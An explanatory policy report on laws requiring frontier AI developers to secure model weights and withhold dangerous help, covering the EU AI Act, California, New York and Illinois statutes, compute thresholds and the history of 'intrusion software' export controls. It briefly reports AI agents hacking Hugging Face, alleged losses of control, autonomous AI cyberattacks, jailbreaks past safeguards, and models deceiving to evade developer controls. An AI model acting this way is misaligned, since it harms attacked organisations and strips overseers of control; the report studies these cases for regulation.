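# Requiring AI developers to secure their systems and withhold dangerous information

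## What would developers have to secure, and what would they have to withhold?

Lawmakers in several countries have repeatedly considered requiring the makers of the most capable AI models to protect their models from theft and misuse, and to stop them from giving dangerous help, such as working attack code or advice on building a biological weapon. In this debate, a *developer* is the organisation that trains a model and decides on its release ("provider" in EU law). A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and laws usually identify it by the computing power used to train it. California and the European Union have already enacted some duties of this kind. In June 2026, the US government responded to a bypassed safeguard with an order that took two of the developer Anthropic's models offline.

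### From training to the user

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called *model weights*, that determine the strength of the connections between its simple processing units. In the first stage of training, pre-training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text and other material, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights each time the model gets something wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. In the second stage, post-training, the developer refines the model, partly by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. The model learns to refuse certain requests at this stage. Such training is one kind of *safeguard*, which is any measure that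 stops a model from giving harmful help. Other safeguards include filters and limits on access.

A trained model's weights are a file that is very expensive to produce but costs almost nothing to copy. Anyone who has a copy can run and alter the model without asking the developer.

Most people who use an AI model never have access to the file. ChatGPT, for instance, is a system that OpenAI has built around models such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and content processing. A user's request goes to the company's servers, which run the model and send back only the answer. The developer can therefore screen requests and answers with a *classifier* (a smaller AI system that blocks content it classifies as harmful), keep records, suspend an account, or change the model quickly.

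An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone may download, after which the developer has none of these controls. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* credits open weights with research and commercial benefits, especially for people with few resources. It also warns that nobody can recall such a model, that its safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can use it unmonitored. Open release is common. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, found that 12 of the 30 developers examined released the weights of their main model.

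### Securing and withholding

Securing a model and withholding dangerous information require different work, although a failure of either can let an attacker use a powerful model. Security means protecting the model from thieves, spies and dishonest employees through encryption, tight limits on which staff can reach the weights, and hired testers who try to break in. Withholding concerns what the model does for a customer who has logged in with a valid account.

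The companies themselves treat these duties separately. A *safety framework* is a developer's written plan for measuring severe risks and matching safeguards to them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compares the frameworks of 12 companies. All 12 include measures against misuse of a deployed model. Eleven include security for the weights; the exception is Naver, a South Korean company. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI likewise has a separate commitment on cybersecurity, which covers unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft.

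The duty to withhold dangerous information depends on the duty to secure the model. METR notes that measures against misuse work only while the developer keeps the weights securely in its possession, since a thief can remove the safeguards. But a developer could guard its weights perfectly and still sell dangerous help to its subscribers.

Some cases, such as *distillation*, could fall under either the duty to secure or the duty to withhold. In distillation, someone trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher", which transfers much of the teacher's ability without copying its weights. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, treats large-scale distillation as an information security issue. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, forbids it in its user terms. A legislator who wanted to cover distillation would have to assign it to one of the two duties or name it explicitly.

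Security now also includes containing the model itself. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, and California sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegations that OpenAI failed to stop the agents and deceived the public about the attack, and that company officials told the attorney general's office of more than 80 losses of control during testing. These are a plaintiff's allegations, not findings. Still, a duty to prevent only the theft of model weights would not cover an event like this one.

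### When the help is an action

"Withholding information" was a fair description of the second duty when models only answered questions, but it fits less well now that *AI agents* can also carry out tasks. An agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser and a memory, and software that lets it plan and carry out many steps towards a goal. It could break into a network for someone without teaching them anything about hacking.

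Attackers now use agents in this way. By September 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*, Google had seen agents run parts of attacks under human direction but had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack in the wild. Two months later it had seen one, as Otto reported in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (2026). The attackers' system watched for security fixes in widely used software, inferred the flaw behind each fix, wrote code to exploit it and ran that code, all without human involvement. It combined frontier models with models on the attackers' own machines, where no developer's filter applies. The same month, The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reported Switzerland's first five confirmed attacks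 with AI agents. Four succeeded, including two against critical infrastructure.

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, covers the longer trend and separates attacks in which AI did some of the work from those in which it only assisted a person.

| Year | Reported attacks involving AI | Attacks in which AI did attack work |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026 (to 17 November) | 177 | 79 |

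The database counts published reports, and an attack that an AI ran is more likely to be reported than one in which a criminal used a chatbot to polish an email. The share may therefore exaggerate the size of the change, though the direction is probably right. The database also lists 25 attacks since 2023 that the AI ran on its own, which is hard to reconcile with Google's "first" unless Google's test, that no human was involved at any stage, is stricter.

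The definition of catastrophic risk in SB 53, California's law on frontier developers, covers a model's actions as well as the help it gives people. One clause concerns a model that gives "expert-level assistance" with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Another concerns a model's own "conduct", without meaningful human oversight, if that conduct is a cyberattack or would be a crime such as theft or extortion if a person did it. Neither clause covers a model that only coaches a human hacker.

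### Four terms

Something is *dual use* if it is useful both for legitimate work and for causing harm. *Regulating Multifunctionality* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) gives the example of a kitchen knife, which can dice a tomato or injure a person depending on who holds it. Likewise, the skill that lets a model write good software also helps it write malicious software.

*Uplift* is how much a model adds to what a person could already do with other available tools. A model that only repeats published instructions adds nothing, but one that corrects a person's mistakes as they work may help them succeed where they would have failed. The amount of uplift depends on which tools the model is compared with, and companies choose different ones. Amazon's threshold for weapons is help beyond publicly available research and tools such as internet search. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical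 threats compares a model with the tools that existed in 2021. As public tools improve, the same model will show less uplift by Amazon's measure, but not by OpenAI's.

A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A *universal jailbreak* is a single method that gets the model to answer a whole class of questions it is meant to refuse.

A *false positive* is a harmless request that a safeguard blocks. For example, a student writing a history essay asks how a famous computer worm of the 1980s spread and gets a refusal. Developers count these as failures too. Klyman quotes Anthropic's documentation for its Claude 3 models, which describes tests for this mistake.

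### The companies' own bans

Companies banned dangerous uses in their own contracts before American or European law required it. An *acceptable use policy* is the part of a developer's terms that lists what users may not do with a model. Klyman collected 30 of these policies and counted 127 distinct restrictions across them, with 69 in Anthropic's policy and 14 in that of a smaller company, Writer. At that time, neither the EU's AI Act nor the voluntary commitments that US companies had made obliged anyone to enforce such a policy or to forbid any particular use. (China had gone further, with official guidance in February 2024 that listed 31 risks.) Developers rarely disclosed how they enforced their policies. An acceptable use policy binds only the user, who may lose an account for breaking it, and does not by itself change the model's answers.

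As AI systems have begun to take actions as well as produce content, these policies have expanded to cover those actions. Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update* (2025) announced a new section on breaking into computers and networks, citing the growing abilities of agents. The current *Usage Policy* forbids users to find or exploit weaknesses in a system "without authorization of the system owner". It permits the same work on a system that the user owns, with the owner's consent, or within a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws. Security professionals can also apply for access with adjusted safeguards. Whether a request breaks the rules can therefore depend on whether the user has permission, which the text of the request may not show.

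### Four kinds of rule and one naive draft

A legislature can turn these policies into law through several kinds of rule, which can be illustrated with a restaurant kitchen. A *design rule* specifies which refrigerator the restaurant must buy. A *performance rule* sets a temperature that the chicken must reach but lets the cook decide how to reach it. A *management rule* requires a written hygiene plan, which the staff must follow and document. *Liability after harm* places no requirements on the kitchen but makes the owner pay diners who fall ill.

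Coglianese and Crum consider all four for AI, along with duties to disclose information. They are least hopeful about design rules, because a regulator would have to foresee uses that surprise even the model's developers. Performance rules look more promising. *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards*, by Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues, describes such a rule as a goal that a company must achieve, often a threshold, and reports that experts generally accept it as the best practice. xAI has set itself the goal that its models answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted biology and chemistry questions on an internal test. That goal is clear, but it covers only the questions on the test. Coglianese and Crum doubt that regulators could specify every problem in advance, or check compliance if they did.

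Coglianese and Crum favour management rules. *Management-Based Regulation*, by Coglianese and Lazer, had earlier studied such rules in food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection. They require a company to write and follow its own plan for managing risks, because the company knows its product best. But a company can fully comply with a bad plan, and Coglianese and Crum warn that companies may make less effort when regulators stop paying attention. Liability doesn't require regulators to foresee harms, but it applies only after the damage is done. A court must also decide whether the developer, the data supplier, a firm that adapted the model or the user caused the harm. California's suit against OpenAI seeks to impose liability under a general law against unfair and unlawful business practices.

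Suppose, then, that a legislator with little time writes this:

> A developer shall secure its model and shall not let it provide hacking instructions.

Most people would agree that developers should secure their systems and withhold dangerous information. As law, the requirement to withhold would be a performance rule that allows no failures, and nearly every word of it would need a definition.

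- "Developer" might mean only the company that trained the model, or also a firm that retrained it for its own product.
- "Secure" needs an opponent. Keeping out a bored teenager and keeping out a foreign intelligence service are different tasks, and keeping an agent in is a third.
- "Its model" could be the weights alone or the whole system around them. It is also unclear whether a copy that a stranger downloaded and altered last year is still the developer's.
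- "Let" leaves open whether a developer breaks the law when a user defeats a safeguard that the developer built with care.
- "Provide" fits a written answer. It fits badly when the agent does the hacking and explains nothing.
- "Hacking" includes the authorised testing that banks and hospitals pay for.
- "Instructions" stretches from a textbook's account of how attacks work to code that runs against a named target, and the draft has no test of uplift to separate them.
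- "Shall not" allows no failures at all, whether the model answers one forbidden request in a billion or one in two.

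## What do the laws already in force require?

The European Union and three US states have enacted laws for frontier developers. Most of their text covers what a developer must plan, write down and report, and none of them contains a sentence like the one drafted above. California's law and the relevant part of the EU's AI Act already apply. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

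### Article 55 of the AI Act

The AI Act reserves its heaviest duties on model makers for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". These are models whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so that a failure could do harm across the EU. Article 55 gives the provider of such a model four duties, on top of the documentation that the Act asks of general-purpose models in general:

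- It must evaluate the model with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". This includes adversarial testing, in which testers attack the model to find its weak points.
- It must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level".
- It must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the European Commission's department for AI.
- It must "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

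The last of these is a duty to secure. A duty to withhold is presumably part of "mitigate", since a provider can hardly reduce the risk of a biological attack while its model explains how to carry one out, but the article doesn't mention refusals or any kind of information. The word "adequate" is also too vague for an engineer to build to. The Commission left the detail to a second document, the Code of Practice.

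### The Code of Practice

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) describes the Code as a voluntary tool that 13 independent experts developed with input from more than 1,000 companies, academics and others. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considered the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

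Signing the Code is voluntary, but every provider of a covered model must comply with Article 55. According to the European Commission, providers can rely on the Code's Safety and Security chapter to comply with the Act. Providers that don't sign must show that they comply by other adequate means. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code in the summer of 2025, while xAI signed only that chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went beyond the Act.

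In the chapter itself, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires each signatory to have a "state-of-the-art" safety framework and sets out a procedure for it. The provider first identifies the risks of its model. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people. For each risk, the provider writes *risk acceptance criteria*, which state in advance how much risk it will tolerate. The criteria use tiers based on what a model can do, and must include at least one tier that the provider's model has not yet reached. The provider then tests the model, allows a safety margin for errors in the tests, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the provider may not simply continue with development or release.

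Suppose a provider defines its tier for cyberattacks as the ability to break into a well-defended company network without help, and its next model comes close in tests. With the margin added, the provider treats the tier as reached. It can then release the model only after showing that its safeguards bring the risk back down.

The Code requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaks. It lists measures a provider might use, including filtering the training data, screening requests and answers, training the model to refuse certain requests, and releasing it in stages. The provider can choose from the list or find something better. It must also set a security goal that names the attackers it intends to keep out, including outsiders and its own staff. A model is exempt from the security commitment if people can already download a more capable one.

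This is mostly a management rule, because the provider writes the plan and chooses the limits. It also includes a performance rule, because the AI Office can object that the limits are too loose or the safeguards too weak for the risk to be "acceptable". The phrase "state of the art" means that the standard changes over time. The Code places it above best practice, at the forefront of research and technology, so a provider that copies the best filters of 2025 may fall short in 2027 even if nobody amends the Code. Legislators therefore do not need to pass a new law every year, but a provider designing a safeguard cannot be certain that it will satisfy the regulator at release.

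Article 55 has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking it during the first year. Hill (2025) explained in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the AI Office can enforce the rules on new models one year after that date and on existing models after two. Since August 2026, the Commission has therefore been able to demand documents, test a new model itself, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict the model or take it off the European market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

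### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first of these state laws and has applied since January 2026. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois with SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026. Illinois borrowed many of its core duties from the other two laws, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, since developers will offer their models in those states as well as everywhere else.

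| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety framework from January 2028 |
| Training operations that bring a model under the law | More than 10^25 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 |
| Yearly revenue at which the heaviest duties begin | No minimum | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
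| Main reader of the safety framework | AI Office | The public | The public | The public |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

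The central duty is almost the same in each state. Under the Illinois Senate's text of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large frontier developer has to write a safety framework, put it into practice, keep to it and publish it where people can easily find it. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten matters, including the thresholds at which it considers a model capable of catastrophe, the safeguards it applies when a model reaches them, its use of outside testers, and the risks from models that its own staff use before release. Another is "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against outsiders and insiders. The word "unreleased" excludes open-weight models, whose weights are already public.

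Developers must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. For a smaller company, this is a short document with details such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. A company with more than $500 million in revenue must add summaries of its risk assessments and their results. Developers may black out trade secrets and details that would endanger security if published, as long as they describe and justify what they removed.

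Both Illinois and California shorten the deadline for reporting an incident to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Illinois adds a yearly independent audit from 2028, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) singles out as new. Illinois also lets a developer comply by following an equivalent federal rule, if one is created and the state agency approves it.

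A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the revenue threshold at which a developer counts as "large". For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the highest European fine would be about $300 million.

### Is there an answer that a model must refuse?

The American laws come closest to requiring developers to withhold dangerous information in their definition of catastrophic risk, which includes "expert-level assistance" in making weapons. The risk must be of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. But the definition only determines which risks the framework has to discuss, and does not forbid the assistance itself. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wrote in its analysis of SB 53 that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what developers disclose and only requires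 them to explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks.

Two hypothetical developers in Illinois in 2028 have each promised in their frameworks to test whether every new model helps with biological weapons. The first runs the test, but a user later jailbreaks the model and gets a dangerous answer, though no harm results. This developer has probably broken no rule, unless its framework promised that this would never happen. The second skips the test, and its model never gives anyone a dangerous answer. It has still failed "to comply with its own frontier AI framework" and can be liable for up to $1 million. A performance rule would instead penalize the first developer and not the second.

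This arrangement also gives developers a reason to promise little, because that leaves them less to violate. They do have to publish their commitments, though, so customers, journalists and legislators can compare them with those of competitors. The laws' one check on bluffing is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

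However, the Illinois act in effect applies a crude test of uplift by excluding from catastrophic risk any information that is "otherwise publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model. California's law has the same exclusion.

The European texts also do not specify any answer that a model must withhold. The Code mentions training a model to refuse "certain requests" as one possible safeguard, but does not list the requests. It does list four risks that providers must examine.

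Some rules outside these four laws do specify content. California's SB 243 only requires operators of companion chatbots to keep a protocol, but it says the protocol must be for preventing the chatbots from producing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. China is the clearest exception, with a technical standard that sets numerical targets for refusals. The frontier laws of the EU and the three states do not specify content, though the EU's regulator can judge the result as well as the plan.

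American legislators considered going further. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The RAISE Act contained a similar ban when New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed it. SB 53 itself was narrowed before it passed. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), the bill's author responded to opponents' concerns by, among other things, dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and removing a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities". The exclusion for public information was added in the same round of concessions.

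It would be unfair to attribute the result to lobbying alone. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, defends the approach as a way for governments to reduce both the risk of entrenching rules that don't work by acting early and the risk of leaving people exposed to serious harm by waiting. SB 53 lets the companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own practices, but requires them to disclose evidence that officials can check and lawmakers can use in later laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also considers compulsory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This argument is close to Coglianese and Crum's case for management rules, and it too depends on officials who keep paying attention.

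California's government no longer thinks disclosure is enough. On 18 November 2026 it released recommendations for stronger rules, summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state, instead of the companies, would set baseline standards for all AI developers. It would also require independent testing throughout training and release, and could order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency. The legislature has not enacted these proposals. If it did, California would have something much closer to a performance rule, depending on what the baseline standards contained.

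### Incidents that the definitions miss

A law built on disclosure is only as good as its definition of what a developer has to disclose, and the state laws define a "critical safety incident" narrowly. In Illinois there are four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, if death or bodily injury results
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true
- loss of control over a model, again if it causes death or bodily injury
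- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

California uses essentially the same four.

Under a literal reading of the first item, a developer would not have to report that a foreign intelligence service had copied a frontier model's complete weights unless someone was hurt. This gap is odd, because the same laws require developers to describe how they protect those weights. Legislators probably wanted to keep minor security lapses out of the reporting system. The EU's Code, by contrast, gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, and it lists the theft of weights as an example.

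A similar gap appeared when OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not apply to the attack. That is consistent with the third item on the list, since an intrusion into a company's computers is a loss of control without bodily injury. Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53 as a state senator, called the choice of the narrower law a mistake. The gap helps explain why California sued OpenAI under a general law instead of SB 53.

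### Models that the threshold misses

All four laws use the amount of computation used in training to decide which models they cover. The state laws set the threshold at 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. An *operation* is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. A chip that performs 10^15 useful operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach the threshold, and 100,000 such chips would take less than 12 days. President Biden's executive order on AI used the same number in October 2023, when no known model had reached it.

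Computation is useful as a legal test because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, whereas nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do until it exists. But computation is only a stand-in for ability, and the relation between the two changes as developers learn to train more efficiently.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. He added that outsiders' estimates had usually been too high.

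California and Illinois count both the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. (Reinforcement learning is training by reward, as in the post-training stage.) The figure also includes post-training, according to an Anthropic employee's clarification reported in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong. So the models in question seem to fall below the states' threshold under the states' own counting method. A reply to the post pointed out that Kaplan wrote "most", so Anthropic's very largest models may have used more.

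Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer by training a single model with more than 10^26 operations. If Anthropic has done so, it owes the state a framework, but the framework and the transparency reports have to cover only its *frontier models*. The law could therefore cover one Claude model and not another released the same year, leaving Anthropic free to publish nothing about the second. Anthropic publishes safety reports on its models anyway, so the gap matters more for a less forthcoming company. It also matters more for a newcomer that reaches the frontier without training any model above the threshold, because SB 53 would require nothing of that company.

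Because computation from all stages of training is counted together, further development can bring a model under the law. Suppose a model's first training run used 6 × 10^25 operations and its post-training used another 3 × 10^25. The total of 9 × 10^25 is below the threshold of 10^26. If the developer spends a further 2 × 10^25 on an improved version, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and the new version is a frontier model. An outside firm that downloads a large open model and adapts it for its own product is not covered, at least in California. The definition of a frontier developer, reproduced in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, covers only a person who has used, or intends to use, computing power above the threshold to train the model. The definition does not mention the computation that went into a "teacher" model whose answers a developer used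 for distillation.

The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, and under the preamble to the AI Act that total includes generating synthetic training data as well as the training itself. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore fall under Article 55 but outside all three state laws. A model above the EU threshold is only presumed to pose systemic risk, and its provider may try to rebut that presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on its capabilities.

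A lower computation threshold covers models of a given ability for longer as developers learn to train them with less computation. Suppose, for illustration, that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. A level that took 10^26 operations at the start would take 3.3 × 10^25 after one year, 1.1 × 10^25 after two and 3.7 × 10^24 after three. New models at that level would fall below the threshold in the states' laws in the first year and below the EU's in the third.

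The power to change the threshold therefore matters as much as where it is set. In the EU, the Commission can change it by a *delegated act*, a rule it adopts under powers in the original law, and the AI Act gives improvements in algorithms as a reason for doing so. An early version of SB 53 gave California's attorney general comparable power to adjust which developers the law covers, but this power was dropped as another concession to opponents. Instead, the Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year and sends recommendations to the legislature, which may ignore them. In Illinois, the state's emergency management agency can suggest updates in a yearly report, first due by January 2029.

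Computation is not easy to replace with a better measure. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers pace their work partly by *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan objects that this ignores everything a model learns afterwards. According to his figures, reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than the company's o3 but a lower score, 137 against 149. Kaplan would consider several things together, including a finished model's abilities, its capacity to evade monitoring and AI's role in building its successors.

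That would track danger more closely than a count of operations does, but it fits poorly with California's law. In its yearly review, the Department of Technology must aim for definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training begins, and that outsiders can verify. Tests of a finished model come too late to be applied before training, and outsiders often need the developer's cooperation to verify them. The department accepted public comments on its first recommendations until June 2026, six months before Kaplan published his figure. The recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

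## Which information counts as dangerous?

A computation threshold determines which models a law covers. A duty to withhold information also needs a definition of that information, and the frontier laws of the EU and the three American states don't supply one. A legislator could define it in at least four ways. Each gives a different ending to the sentence "a developer shall not let its model provide ...":

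- *By topic*: an answer on any subject in a published list, whoever asks for it.
- *By intent*: help to a user who the developer knows, or should realise from the evidence it has, means to do harm or lacks permission from the people affected.
- *By public availability*: an answer about a listed danger, unless people can already find it in substantially similar form in a source other than an AI model.
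- *By uplift*: an answer that makes a person substantially more likely to succeed at a listed harm than the same person would be with the best other tools.

The definitions based on public availability and uplift still need a list of dangers. Without one, they would also cover a new poem, since nobody could have found it in a library. But the list can be short and general, such as "weapons and cyberattacks", because the rest of the definition narrows it.

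### A list of topics

A topic rule is the easiest to apply. The developer doesn't need to know who is asking, why, or what is already on the internet, and a regulator can check compliance with a set of test questions. Users also can't get around the rule with a cover story, because it applies whatever their reason for asking.

The requirement to withhold information works best when few people have a legitimate need for it. Some vaccine researchers need to know what makes a virus spread more easily, but they are few, they mostly work for institutions that can vouch for them, and refusing everyone else does little harm. Many more people need information about hacking, because every organisation with a network, such as a hospital, needs someone to protect it who knows how attackers get in. Publishing a software flaw also tends to get it repaired. According to Anthropic, security specialists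 have long held that defenders gain more from responsible disclosure than attackers do, and the US government agrees. For a new virus, the closest equivalent to a software patch is a vaccine, which takes far longer to make and distribute.

SB 53 reflects this difference, whether or not its drafters intended it to. Its clause on "expert-level assistance" names four kinds of weapon and leaves out hacking. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, adds a "cyber weapon" to the same four. The bill would therefore also cover a model that only coaches a human hacker, if the potential harm was catastrophic. But it doesn't define "cyber weapon", and governments have struggled to define something similar in the past.

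### The attempt to define "intrusion software"

During the Arab Spring, it emerged that repressive governments were using Western surveillance software to spy on dissidents. In 2013, Britain and France persuaded the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 countries that coordinate their export controls on arms and dual-use goods, to add "intrusion software" to its lists. Companies would need a government licence to sell the listed items abroad (Hinck, 2018, *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*).

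To count as intrusion software, software had to be designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat protective measures. It also had to extract data from a device, or change the normal course of a program so that the program would run instructions from outside. The members controlled the products that create, deliver or operate intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself. They were targeting the kind of toolkit that companies sell to police forces and intelligence agencies.

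The definition described what code does, but defensive code often does the same things. The security companies Symantec and FireEye objected that it covered ordinary protective products, which hook into other programs to modify their code. The control on technology also threatened the *proof of concept*, code that a researcher writes to show that a flaw is real.

The US Commerce Department then widened the scope. Its draft rule of May 2015, the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada. It expressly covered products for *penetration testing*, in which a company has its own network attacked to find weak points, and "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities" of computers. The department would by default have refused licences for products that could exploit a *zero-day*,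 a flaw the software's maker has not yet had a chance to fix. According to Hinck, a researcher might have needed a licence even to show an exploit to a foreign national.

The draft received 264 public comments. Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, called its language "overbroad, vague" and complained that the department's FAQ had resolved neither problem. eWeek's *Tech Allies Lobby to Keep U.S. Rule From Fettering Security Research* reported that the organisers of Pwn2Own, a contest in which hackers demonstrate new flaws, had cancelled an event in Japan because getting licences in Wassenaar countries was too complicated.

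The department withdrew the draft. The US delegation asked the other members for narrower language in 2016 without success, but they agreed to it in December 2017. The members limited the software control to products for the "command and control" of intrusion software. They exempted updates that a system's owner has authorised and technology that people share to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to an attack. The United States published its final rule in the Federal Register (2022), nine years after the original definition. Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls* describes the licence exception that came with the new American controls, which lets people send such material to most countries for vulnerability disclosure or attack response.

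The members did not find a description of code that covered attackers' tools but not defenders'. They kept the broad definition and exempted certain purposes, so the rule depended less on topic and more on intent. Judging intent is workable for exports, which involve a seller, a named customer and often paperwork, but a chatbot's developer may know nothing about a user beyond a payment card and a one-sentence request.

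### The person behind the request

Most people think intent is what matters. Breaking into a bank's network is a crime if a thief does it, but not if a tester does it at the bank's request. A rule based on intent would not restrict the tester, and it would cover harmful requests that no list of dangerous topics is likely to include, such as a thief's request for a polite email asking staff to confirm their passwords.

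Suppose two people ask a model for code that exploits a known flaw in a certain version of a web server. One has a contract with the server's owner and the other doesn't. Their requests are identical, and both will say they have a contract if the model asks. A definition based on intent gives the right result for each of them, but the developer can't apply it because it can't tell them apart. In practice, it would catch people who name their victim or say they want revenge, but miss anyone who lies competently.

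Checking who is making a request can work better than checking the request itself. Anthropic, for example, lets security professionals apply for access with adjusted safeguards. But this favours people with an employer who can vouch for them over students, hobbyists and the volunteers who maintain much of the world's free software. It also assumes that a tool stays with the people who had good reasons to have it. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has warned about attackers who use AI agents with software originally designed for *red teaming* (authorised mock attacks).

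### Facts that are already public

The FRONTIER Act avoids the question of intent by using the same exclusion for public information as California's and Illinois's laws. Its clause matches word for word the one in *California SB 53* (2025), the AGORA database's copy of the California act. Information falls outside catastrophic risk if "a source" already makes it "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form". That source can't be a *foundation model*, the term both texts use for a general-purpose AI model.

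There is a good case for exempting information that is already public. A model that refuses to repeat what anyone can find in a library book protects nobody and frustrates students, and a ban on repeating published facts would invite a challenge under free-speech law. The test also looks fairly objective, since a developer can defend an answer by pointing to a book that contains the same information.

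A model seldom copies its answer from a single source, so it can be unclear whether the answer was already "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form". Suppose a dangerous project takes twelve steps, each described somewhere in public: one in a doctoral thesis, one in a patent, and several in old forum posts, some of which are wrong. A model might find all twelve, discard the errors, put the steps in order and explain them in plain language.

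If the clause applies to each fact separately, the exclusion for public information covers the answer because every item was public, and the developer need not treat the answer as a catastrophic risk. If the clause applies to the answer as a whole, the exclusion does not cover it, because no public source contains anything like it.

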